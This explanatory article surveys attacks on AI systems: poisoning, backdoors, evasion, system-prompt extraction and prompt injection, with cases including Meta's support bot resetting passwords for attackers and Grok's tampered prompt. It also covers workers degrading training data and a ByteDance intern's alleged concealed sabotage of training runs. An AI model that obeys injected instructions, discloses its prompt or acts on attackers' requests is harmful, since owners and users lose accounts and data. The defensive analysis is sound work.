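# Insider, criminal and military attacks on AI systems

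## What can be attacked in an AI system, and who attacks it

An AI system is software in which at least one part, the model, learned its behaviour from data instead of being given instructions by a programmer. Banks use such systems to spot fraud, armies use them to recognise vehicles, and many shops use them to answer customers. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, disable it or take something from it. The points where an opponent can do any of this make up the system's attack surface. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on such attacks to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable.

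Attacks on AI differ from attacks carried out with AI. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a thousand scam emails is using a working system against other people, while one who gets a shop's chatbot to send the scam from the shop's own address has attacked the chatbot. The two kinds of attack overlap in the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past the limits its developer set. The attacker breaks a safeguard, which is an attack on AI, in order to use the system against somebody else, which is an attack carried out with AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this as a separate aim called "misuse enablement".

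### From training data to daily use

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop will probably take an existing large language model (a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue a text), train it further on the shop's own records and connect it to the order database. Several organisations will have handled the system before any customer uses it.

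The first target is the training data. Developers of large models gather text from all over the web, and an attacker can put text there too. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Some published training sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the domains and change the content at those addresses. When the shop adjusts the model on old customer conversations, anyone who wrote part of those conversations can also influence what the model learns. An attacker can also use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the shop's case, the trigger might be an odd phrase that always gets the customer a refund.

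Poisoning is hard to carry out because few outsiders control anyone's training process. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter.

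Anyone who can edit a model's training code can tamper with the model, which means changing the system itself rather than its inputs. The change can be very small. For example, many networks switch off some of their units at random during training, and an attacker who controls that randomness can make the finished model worse at chosen categories. Much training code also comes from free libraries that strangers maintain, which makes supply-chain attacks possible. These are attacks on software, data or a supplier that the real target relies on.

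Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief who gets the file has most of the product. A rival without the file can use distillation, which means asking the assistant a great many questions and training another model on its answers. Research that Vassilev and colleagues cite found that queries cannot recover a model exactly but can produce a different model that does the job about as well.

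Next the shop writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user message, such as to be polite and never to refund more than £50 without asking a human. Customers do not see this text, but they can often extract it, and an attacker who does so learns which rules to work around. In one set of experiments, a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation so far, recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for certain models.

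Once the assistant is running, most attackers can reach only its inputs. Evasion means changing a trained model's input so that the model misclassifies or misses something. If the shop uses an image model to check photographs of damaged goods, a customer could evade it by retouching a picture until the claim goes through. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020, many of them by people seeking unemployment benefits who wore masks or used pictures of somebody else. Such attackers seldom use the finely calculated distortions common in the research literature. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had classified with low confidence, researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored by cropping, masking and blurring.

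In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text. If an assistant looks up a product review while handling a customer's complaint, the review arrives in the same text as the complaint and the system prompt, and the model can treat a sentence in it as a command. Criminals use prompt injection, but so has Alibaba Cloud. It sent AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

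A model with connected tools can do much more harm than one that can only talk, which may embarrass its owner. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding faults in customer service chatbots. Several of these chatbots would email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message to pass as a genuine customer, then used a plain instruction in the chat to send someone else a phishing email from the company's own mailbox.

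Criminals exploited a similar weakness at Meta. In March 2026 the company announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram to help people with account problems. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region and then asked the assistant for access. The assistant sent password resets to email addresses that the attackers supplied. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta notified at least 20,225 people. SecurityWeek reports that the number of victims may be smaller, because the rightful owners may have made some of the logins that Meta counted.

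The assistant runs on computers in buildings, which can be physically attacked. Cutting the power or wrecking the cooling stops the assistant, however good its software is, and a missile strike can stop it more permanently. Hardware can also be attacked less conspicuously. For example, researchers have reconstructed simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off. Most shops will rent their computing, and *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2024) points out that this requires a lot of trust in the provider, which could watch, copy or alter whatever runs on its machines.

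### Why nobody can read a model for faults

In its breach notice, Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path" that failed to check whether the email address in a request matched the one on file. The company said, "The tool itself worked properly," which is a generous description given that the support tool sent reset links to strangers. If Meta's diagnosis is right, the repair was quick because the fault was in human-written code, which a programmer could find and fix.

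The learned part of a system cannot be repaired this way. Training adjusts a set of numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs look right on the examples. No single number stands for "never refund more than £50", and no engineer can read through the file and confirm that the rule will hold. The shop can test the assistant, but only on a small fraction of what customers might type, and an attacker will look for failures in the rest.

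Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so people rely on most defences only because they seem to work. Many have failed when someone tried hard enough to break them. Two researchers got past ten methods for detecting doctored inputs, and another team broke 13 published defences against evasion. Backdoors may be a worse problem, because without some assumption about how the attacker went about it, a planted backdoor can't be distinguished from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

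Randomised smoothing is one partial exception. It has a model classify many copies of an input, each with a little random noise, and takes the most common answer. For some inputs this proves that no change below a certain size will alter the result, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The guarantee is useful for an image classifier, but it does little for the shop, because the attacker can write a different sentence.

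A more practical approach is to design the rest of the system not to trust the model. The shop would enforce its £50 limit in the ordinary payment code, where no conversation can change it, and only mention the limit in the system prompt.

### Goal, knowledge and access

Security specialists describe an attacker by asking what that person wants, knows about the system and can reach. The scheme grew out of *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used slightly different categories. It classified attacks by whether they alter the training or only probe the finished system, whether they have one target or will take any, and whether they let something bad through or produce so many errors that the system becomes useless. It treated the attacker's knowledge separately. Biggio and Roli drew on that taxonomy and later extensions of it for a framework of goal,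 knowledge and capability, where capability mostly means access.

Attackers' goals vary. The shop's attacker may want an undeserved refund or other customers' addresses, or may want the shop to stop using the assistant. Barreno and colleagues had already recognized this last possibility. Their running example was a program that watches a network for break-ins. An attacker who gets the program to reject enough legitimate connections may drive the administrator to switch it off.

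A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Biggio and Roli observe that attackers are rarely completely ignorant, since anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals. Attackers who don't know the model's design can train a substitute model, work out an attack on it and try that attack on the real target, where it often succeeds. Keeping the design secret therefore gives less protection than a company might hope.

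Access decides which attacks are possible at all, and also what they cost. Barreno and colleagues worked out the cost for one simple case. Their detector accepts as normal any data point inside a sphere of fixed radius, centred on the average of its past data, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker knows all of this, supplies all the new data and wants the detector to accept one particular point outside the sphere. The best plan is to place points on the very edge, in the direction of the goal. The detector accepts each one, and each one drags the average, and the sphere with it, slightly closer. If the detector starts with *N* honest points and the attacker has to move the sphere by *D* times its radius, the number of points *M* that the attacker needs is

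*M* ≥ *N*(eᴰ − 1)

With 1,000 legitimate points already in the data, moving the average by one radius takes about 1,700 poisoned points, two radii about 6,400 and three about 19,100. The number rises steeply because each added point also enlarges the dataset, so the next one moves the average less. An attacker who adds the points over fewer rounds of retraining needs even more of them, and faster drift is easier to notice. Modern assistants are far more complex than this model, and a real attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Still, the model suggests why a system that has little legitimate data and retrains on whatever comes in is a tempting target.

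### The actors

d'Aliberti and colleagues divide the people who endanger an AI system into outsiders, malicious insiders and careless insiders. An insider is a person who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises. By the figures they cite, insiders account for 55 per cent of cybersecurity incidents, and 57 per cent of those are intentional, which puts deliberate insider attacks at roughly three in ten of the total. The numbers cover computer security in general, so they are a loose guide to AI. The careless insider, who pastes confidential records into a public chatbot, is nobody's opponent but may well leave a door open for one.

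| Actor | Usual aim | Starting access |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker | Make the replacement system look bad, or delay it | Authorised: may supply or correct its training examples and works alongside it |
| Aggrieved or dismissed employee | Revenge, or a hold over the employer | The code, data and passwords that came with the job, including any the employer forgot to cancel |
| Spy | Copy weights, methods or data without anyone noticing | A job at the company, a recruited insider, or a way in through the network |
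| Criminal | Money | The same chat window as any customer, stolen passwords, or software that the target downloads |
| Activist | Publicity, or an end to a system they object to | Public inputs, the street outside the premises, sometimes a sympathetic employee |
| Enemy force | Blind, mislead or destroy the system | Whatever its sensors can see, its radio and network links, and any hardware within range of weapons |

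These categories of attacker overlap. A dismissed engineer can sell a password to a criminal, and a spy may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break in. An attacker's starting access is still a good guide to which part of the system will be harmed first, and an owner can find it out in advance, which is seldom true of motives. Security teams then grade attackers by skill and resources and rank the resulting threats (see "Building a threat model for a driverless supply truck").

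The people who attacked Meta's assistant wanted accounts, some of which ended up for sale on the dark web, according to SecurityWeek. They had the same access as any member of the public and needed to know only that the assistant could reset a password. By contrast, a support worker about to be replaced by such an assistant knows which questions it answers badly, may have written the conversations used to train it, and gets what they want if it simply performs badly.

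## Workers asked to train the AI that replaces them

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record how they worked. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents to do office tasks by themselves. It was also cutting about a tenth of its workforce, and many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the programme or make it optional. One employee told the BBC that the situation was "very dystopian", according to Quartz (2026).

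Meta made some concessions in a memo of 2 June, which told employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Three weeks later it paused the whole programme because any employee had been able to access the recordings. Landymore's *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (2026) reports that the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and everything people had typed into AI tools. Meta's chief technology officer had promised that the data would be "tightly controlled". Meta said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly.

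Meta's employees opposed the programme openly, with a petition and angry posts on internal message boards. Workers who expect open protest to fail could resist in less visible ways.

### Holding back and discrediting

Employers need workers' help because much of what makes someone good at a job is never written down. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) gives the example of Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm that tried using large language models to pick out relevant news for its investors. General-purpose models were right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help. Bridgewater then had its own experts help train a smaller model, which was right about 85 per cent of the time. Most of that improvement came from the experts' judgment, which they could have withheld.

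Gans and Landry call it obstruction when a worker keeps up her normal output but leaves the AI system little to learn from. Their examples are withholding context when diagnosing a problem, leaving exceptions unlabelled and dealing with customers on unrecorded channels.

A support worker at the online shop with the £50 refund limit might refund a customer £80 because the courier has lost two of his parcels. If she records the reason, a model trained on the case can learn when an exception is fair. If she leaves it out, the case looks like an arbitrary breach of the rule. A model trained on many such cases may learn to be too generous, or may treat them as noise and refuse refunds to customers who deserve them. Even without the recorded reason, the customer gets his refund and the work looks well done to the manager.

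She can also keep her work out of the company's records by phoning the customer or asking a colleague for advice in a private chat. The company's files then contain the complaint and the solution, but not how she reached it. Much work already happens this way without anyone meaning harm. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a survey of 1,039 full-time US workers in which 59 per cent said that their personal emails or chats contained information relevant to their work.

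Producing poor output on purpose takes more nerve. The support worker might write bad sample answers, or mark the assistant's good answers as wrong when the shop asks her to rate them. Both are data poisoning by an insider, unlike the public campaigns in "Poisoned training data and hidden triggers", which outsiders run. She might also let the assistant's mistakes reach customers instead of correcting them as she normally would. This doesn't change the model, but it lowers people's opinion of it. A subtler way to discredit the assistant is to report all of its failures and none of its successes, since each report is true.

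In a large company, thousands of ordinary transcripts will outweigh one employee's bad ones. But AI firms that adapt an assistant to a client often ask for recordings of the client's best performers, according to Cullen and colleagues, and these may be a small group. Canadian HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates ‘perverse incentive structure’* quotes an expert named Hannigan, who warns that a flaw in such data can affect thousands of interactions before anyone detects it. Hannigan worries more that people will stop doing their best work once they realise it trains their replacement.

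### How common it is

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, economists at Harvard and MIT. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises the March 2026 version. The researchers recruited 971 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including their answers to this survey. The other half watched a matching video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey data. Of those told about AI training, 41 per cent refused the offer, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

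In the scripts that Cullen and colleagues printed in 2025, both videos told viewers that AI might be able to do some of their tasks, but only one added that AI could learn those tasks from recordings of people at work. If the design was the same in 2026, that year's gap of 16 percentage points would measure the effect of learning where the training data comes from, apart from any general fear of AI. Participants also had a stake in the choice, because Prolific's users earn money by answering surveys and companies already build AI systems that imitate survey-takers. The researchers were offering to buy data that could help train a competitor.

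Refusing to sell old answers is far from damaging a system. The 2025 draft also found much weaker effects on some questions. The video made people only about 3 per cent less willing to let the researchers train a model on their answers, a result at the edge of statistical significance. That question mentioned no bonus, which may explain some of the difference. In questions about people's main jobs, the video raised a combined measure of reluctance to document their work, accept more monitoring or share private notes by 35 per cent. A second measure, which covered working more slowly, doing worse work and avoiding monitored systems, rose by 19 per cent, but the researchers could not rule out chance. The draft is therefore better evidence that workers would withhold information than that they would deliberately work badly, and both findings rely on what people said they would do.

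Most workers could withhold some information about their work. Gans and Landry cite a 2026 survey by Cullen and colleagues in which 91 per cent of full-time US workers named at least one way to limit what their employer records about their work. They most often chose talking off the record and writing less detailed documentation, neither of which necessarily reduces their output.

Two other surveys, which produced more alarming numbers, were paid for by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In 2025, 31 per cent of employees surveyed admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, and in 2026 the figure was 29 per cent. But Writer's definition of sabotage includes using AI tools that the company has not approved, which may break a rule and create a security risk but is hardly resistance to AI. Only about one in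 ten employees in the 2025 survey reported deliberately degrading the work. Writer also has a commercial interest in attributing problems to its customers' staff rather than to its product.

One in ten is the more useful number, though it's still rough. Some people will hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, and others may make ordinary foot-dragging sound bolder than it was.

### What cooperation costs the employer

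Economists have begun to work out what an employer must pay for honest training, and they disagree about which way wages will go. In the model that Cullen and colleagues built, the firm and its workers bargain again after the AI has learned. The worker's new wage is her share of whatever she can produce beyond what the AI could produce without her:

wage = *γ*(*θ* − *α*)

Here *θ* is the worker's output, *α* is the AI's output and *γ* is the share her bargaining strength gets her. If she produces 100 and gets half, she earns 50 before the AI exists. Once the firm owns a system that can produce 60 without her, she earns 20. A worker who foresees this has good reason to keep the system bad, even if that takes some effort. Withholding also lowers current output in this model, so it can leave both sides worse off than if the AI had never existed. In that case, the firm would do better to promise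 not to train on its workers' data.

Gans and Landry look at an earlier stage, when the firm hires the worker and sets the wage before the system has learned anything. They find that the wage has to rise. They build on a 1984 model by the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a firm cannot watch its workers all the time, so it pays them more than they could get elsewhere to ensure that they would be worse off if they lost the job.

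Suppose the worker earns a wage *w* and effort costs her *c*, both per year. She discounts the future at rate *r*, and the firm catches shirkers at rate *s*, so that *s* = 0.5 means once every two years on average. Losing the job leaves her with nothing. The value of a job is what she gains from it each year, divided by the discount rate plus the rate at which the job ends. Without AI, a diligent worker keeps her job for good and a shirker keeps it until the firm catches her:

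diligent: (*w* − *c*)/*r*  shirking: *w*/(*r* + *s*)

Diligence pays as long as *w* is at least *c*(*r* + *s*)/*s*.

Now the firm adds an AI system that learns from her work and finishes learning at rate *m*, at which point her job ends. The diligent worker's job is now worth only (*w* − *c*)/(*r* + *m*). The shirker's is worth what it was before, because she gives the system nothing to learn from and so never trains her replacement. The firm has to close the gap with money, and the lowest wage that makes diligence worthwhile becomes

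*w* = *c*(*r* + *s*)/(*s* − *m*)

If effort costs the worker 1 a year, the discount rate is 0.05, shirkers are caught at a rate of 0.5 and training takes four years on average (*m* = 0.25), the wage needed to prevent shirking doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. The threat of dismissal is much weaker because a diligent worker will lose her job too.

The worker gains, because the job was worth 2 to her before the AI and is now worth 4, even though it will end. If her output is worth 2 a year, the firm is paying her more than she produces, which may still make sense because she is also building it an asset. A slow-learning system can even create a job that would not otherwise exist. But the required wage rises steeply as *m* approaches *s*. At *m* = 0.45 it is 11, and beyond 0.5 no wage is high enough. The firm then hires nobody, so the system never learns the job.

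The worker can also obstruct by doing her normal work for her normal wage while making sure that the system learns nothing. If the firm catches obstruction at rate *o*, her job is worth (*w* − *c*)/(*r* + *o*), compared with (*w* − *c*)/(*r* + *m*) if she cooperates. The numerators are the same, so she will obstruct whenever *m* is greater than *o*, meaning that the system would replace her sooner than the firm would catch her. A higher wage doesn't discourage obstruction, because it is worth at least as much to someone who plans to keep the job longer.

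If the firm would need ten years on average to notice obstruction, it can't safely train the system in four. It must either get better at noticing or slow the training down. In the model it slows down, so the possibility of obstruction delays the AI even though nobody actually obstructs. Gans and Landry also find a second reason for the firm to limit the speed of training. Above a certain speed, faster training raises the worker's gains by more than it raises the total to be shared, and the firm doesn't want to pay for that.

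The proposed remedy is a bonus that the firm pays when training is complete. It should equal what the job was worth to the worker without AI, which is *c*/*s*, or 2 in the example. The bonus then fully compensates her for losing the job, so she has no reason to delay training, and the necessary wage falls back to 1.1. The bonus is a little under two years' pay, but the firm's total expected cost, in today's money, still drops from about 7.3 to 5.3, and it can train the AI as fast as the technology allows.

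It is hard to convince the worker that the firm will pay the bonus, and a worker who doubts it will behave as if there were no bonus. Gans and Landry point out that once the system works, the firm gains by denying that this worker's cooperation completed it. The firm also usually decides what counts as complete, so it could keep adding things for the system to learn, or dismiss the worker a month before the end. At a company like Meta, where thousands of people supply recordings, nobody could tell whose keystrokes completed the system. The promise would be easier to believe if both sides agreed on a test beforehand and an outsider ran it and held the money.

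Both models simplify a great deal. Meta had already set its employees' salaries when the recording began, so a model in which the firm sets pay at hiring only partly describes their situation. The two wage predictions are compatible, since Gans and Landry suggest that wages could rise while a system is learning and fall afterwards for the workers who remain.

### The workers' case

Employers may see a worker who withholds her knowledge as leaving gaps in the training data, but withholding it may be her only bargaining power. In The Straits Times, the columnist Sarah O'Connor asks whether it isn't safer for workers to make their employers keep paying by the hour for what they know. Workers also have reasons to cooperate, such as a say in how the tools work and perhaps more interesting work and higher pay. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) analyses the same choice for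 a worker who can train an AI "twin" of herself, which might help her do better work in her own style or eventually replace her.

O'Connor compares the present with the early 20th century, when the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers into American factories with stopwatches to record how workers did their jobs. Managers then used these records to dictate every task and the time allowed for it, and workers went on strike. O'Connor thinks today's experienced workers have more leverage than Taylor's, because a stopwatch cannot capture expert judgment and the firm needs their active help. Recording software like Meta's may be an attempt to do without that help, although a log of keystrokes doesn't show the reasons for what someone did.

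US law gives workers little to bargain with. Cullen and colleagues explain that employees generally have no explicit rights over the data their work generates, and that their employer owns the copyright in what they produce on the job. Contracts can change this, as in 2023, when the American screen actors' union won terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. It isn't sabotage for an actor to refuse consent under that contract, or for a Meta employee to pause the recording for half an hour with a control that Meta provided. Someone who accepts pay to label records and deliberately mislabels them has a much weaker defence. Deleting the records is the kind of conduct covered in "Sabotage by aggrieved and dismissed staff".

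About 70 per cent of the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed in 2025 liked the idea of owning and selling their own work data, but workers who bargain separately may undercut one another. If two support workers know exactly the same things, the second set of transcripts is worthless once the firm has bought the first, so neither worker can hold out for a good price. In the extreme case, where everyone's data is interchangeable, the workers get none of the gains from AI. If they own the data together and the firm must buy all of it or none, they can't undercut one another. In the model, this gives the firm its full training data and leaves both sides better off than they were without AI. The model leaves out disagreements inside the union, which could be considerable in practice. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* similarly argues that the balance of power in the Meta case favours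 employers, but that workers can push back if they use their rights together.

Workers who have reason to want a system gone may also be right in their complaints about it. Meta's employees, who had every reason to want the recording programme gone, objected to it on privacy grounds, and within weeks of the June memo the company was investigating how their private conversations had become visible to the whole workforce. They also complained that the software drained their batteries and used too much data, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*.

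### Telling a discredited system from a defective one

When an employer hears that a new AI assistant is useless, it's much easier to start by checking whether the complaint is accurate, since that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. Many new systems perform poorly without any sabotage. A Bridgewater employee who said that the general-purpose models couldn't be trusted, for example, would have been describing models that were wrong half the time.

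The online shop could take 200 customer queries that its staff settled before anyone had heard about the assistant, and have the assistant answer them too. Experienced people from another branch would then grade the human and AI answers, mixed together, without knowing which were which. If the assistant does badly, it is defective, whatever the support team's motives. The shop should also use the logged conversations to replay the specific failures that the team reported. It should run each case several times, because a real fault will usually recur, but language models can answer the same question differently each time.

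If the assistant passes the test but fails in daily use, something about its use must differ from the test. The cause may be sabotage, but the support team may also be sending it harder queries than those in the test, the shop may have changed its returns policy since the test cases were settled, or the screen may hide the button that people need. Watching a few willing employees use the assistant for a day would probably reveal most of these problems.

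The training data can provide further evidence if the shop has recorded who supplied what and when. The shop can retrain the model without one group's examples and see whether the answers improve. It can also mix queries with known answers into the workers' labeling queue to see who gets easy ones wrong. A sudden drop in quality just after the company announces job cuts would be suspicious, but none of these signs is proof. The most experienced workers often get the strangest cases, so their examples may look the worst, and people who have just heard that they may lose their jobs make more honest mistakes.

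Accusing individuals is even riskier. Suppose Writer's figure is right and one in ten workers degrade their output on purpose. If the shop has a test that catches eight in ten of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the others, then in a team of 100 it would flag 8 saboteurs and 9 innocent people. A manager who disciplined all 17 would punish more innocent people than saboteurs, and the rest of the team would learn to stop reporting faults. The shop can still use the test to choose which examples to check again before training on them, without accusing anybody.

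Withheld knowledge is harder to detect than bad data, because a missing explanation looks the same whether the worker hid it, forgot it or didn't think it worth recording. The shop can compare how much people documented before and after the announcement, but a drop won't show what they left out. To find that out, it has to ask someone who knows the work and has no reason to keep quiet. When Ford's automated quality systems performed poorly, the company rehired veteran engineers to train them.

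## Sabotage by aggrieved and dismissed staff

Workers can leave an AI system incomplete by withholding what they know. An engineer with the right password can also ruin a working system, and colleagues may spend months blaming the hardware. Several researchers accuse a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, of doing roughly this.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who was an intern on its commercial technology team. In an internal notice that November, the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July to disrupt a research project's training runs. According to the South China Morning Post, the company said he did it because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. In AI research, those resources are mostly time on GPUs, the processors that train models. ByteDance sued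 Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, note that it's unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, or to seek so much money.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the ByteDance intern had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, traces a figure of $10 million to social media, though Fortune's headline presented it as fact. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public. In court it had reason to claim more, but it still sought only about a ninth of the $10 million.

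According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship pay. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited pay may be part of that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

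A breach of contract doesn't establish how much Tian did, and his own account has changed. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance*, cites a company insider as saying that in 2024 Tian denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation. On a podcast in October 2026, he admitted interfering with one colleague's work. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's computing jobs, and that he did this about five times in ten days. He says the other intern had been stopping people's jobs and the team's managers did nothing. He denies that he wanted the GPUs for himself and rejects the word "poisoning".

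Former colleagues published a reply on the day the podcast came out. They accuse Tian of sabotaging two projects from March to the end of July, three months longer than ByteDance alleged. The first was LlamaGen, an image-generation research project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. The second was Goku, a video-generation project to which the company had begun moving much of its computing power. If the colleagues are right about LlamaGen, Tian's explanation looks weaker, because the project was small and nobody was yet fighting over large amounts of computing power. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that many of the alleged faults left GPUs idle, which would not have freed any for the people Tian says he was defending.

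The colleagues have a stake in the dispute. They say they lost months of work, and in their statement they warn investors about Tian, who had just raised nearly $30 million for a start-up. But several of them signed it with their real names, and 凤凰网 confirmed that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. Tian had not publicly answered their detailed charges by mid-October. He admits that he deliberately stopped another person's training jobs, but the longer and subtler campaign remains an allegation by named witnesses.

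### How sabotage passes for a failed run

To train a large model, a program shows it a batch of examples, measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce that error. The program repeats this for days or weeks. Large projects spread the work over many machines, which have to combine their results before moving on, so one stalled machine can hold up hundreds of GPUs.

Large training runs are often disrupted without any sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An extra crash would be unlikely to make anyone suspect a colleague. Sometimes the model's error rises suddenly, perhaps because of bad data or because the training program is changing the model too much at each step. Engineers usually go back to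 the last saved copy of the model and try again.

The tampering that Tian's former colleagues describe would have looked like these ordinary problems. In 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they say that one change made the model learn in the wrong direction and another doubled the size of its adjustments while the logs kept showing normal values. They say a third change made a machine occasionally skip the step where all the machines combine their results, which froze the whole job.

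Engineers would normally track down such a fault by repeating the run exactly. Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, but they are generated from a fixed starting value called a seed, so the same seed produces the same order every time. The colleagues say that Tian removed the fixed seed. If so, a fault might appear in one run and not in the next, and engineers could not repeat the faulty run exactly to find the cause.

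Faults that come and go also make it hard to know when a repair has worked. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row when nobody has fixed anything is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the fault appears in one run out of five. A team that replaces a network cable and then gets ten clean runs may think that the cable was to blame, but there was an 11 per cent chance of ten clean runs even if replacing it fixed nothing. Reducing that chance to below 1 per cent takes 21 clean runs, each of which may occupy hundreds of GPUs.

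The Goku team spent from May to July on this kind of search. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock, according to 虎嗅网. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an undated report by Tian's accusers, alleges that he attended the debugging meetings and changed his code to avoid whatever his colleagues planned to check next. Tian was the first author of the award-winning paper, which was about image generation. His accusers concede that the paper is technically sound but want the conference to reconsider the award.

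The search ended on 30 July, when a team member noticed odd changes to PyTorch, the software library that the team used for training, on one machine. Reviewing the project's own code would not have revealed these changes. The accusers say that Tian made them inside containers, the packages of software in which training jobs run, and that the team's version-control system did not track containers. Login records then showed that Tian was the only person apart from the machine's owners who had logged in to the machine. The next day the team found suspicious files in his personal folder.

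A fairly easy check could have shortened those months. Before each run, a program can compute a fingerprint of every file in the container, including the libraries, and compare it with the fingerprint of an approved copy. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint. The check has to run from somewhere ordinary users can't alter, since anyone who can rewrite PyTorch can probably rewrite a checking program on the same machine. It won't catch a saboteur who tampers with files after the run has started, so the team still needs to limit who can log in to whose machines.

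### Who changed Grok's instructions

Changing a system prompt takes much less skill than corrupting a training run, because the prompt is ordinary text and a change takes effect at once. On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects such as baseball. In some replies Grok said its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as real, though chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

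xAI responded the next day. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company normally reviewed such changes, but this person had got around the review. xAI did not name anyone or give a motive. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

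It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. If that's true, the employee was careless, and the company had good reason to tighten its controls well before May.

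Many people doubted xAI's May explanation because Musk had repeatedly made similar claims about South Africa. No public evidence shows that he ordered the change, but only xAI has the records of who edited the prompt and on whose instructions, so outsiders can't check its account. An employer that suffers sabotage usually wants to find the culprit, so its account deserves some trust. xAI's account deserves less because blaming an unnamed employee also cleared its management. An outside auditor could have settled the question by reading the change log and interviewing the person whose login appeared in it.

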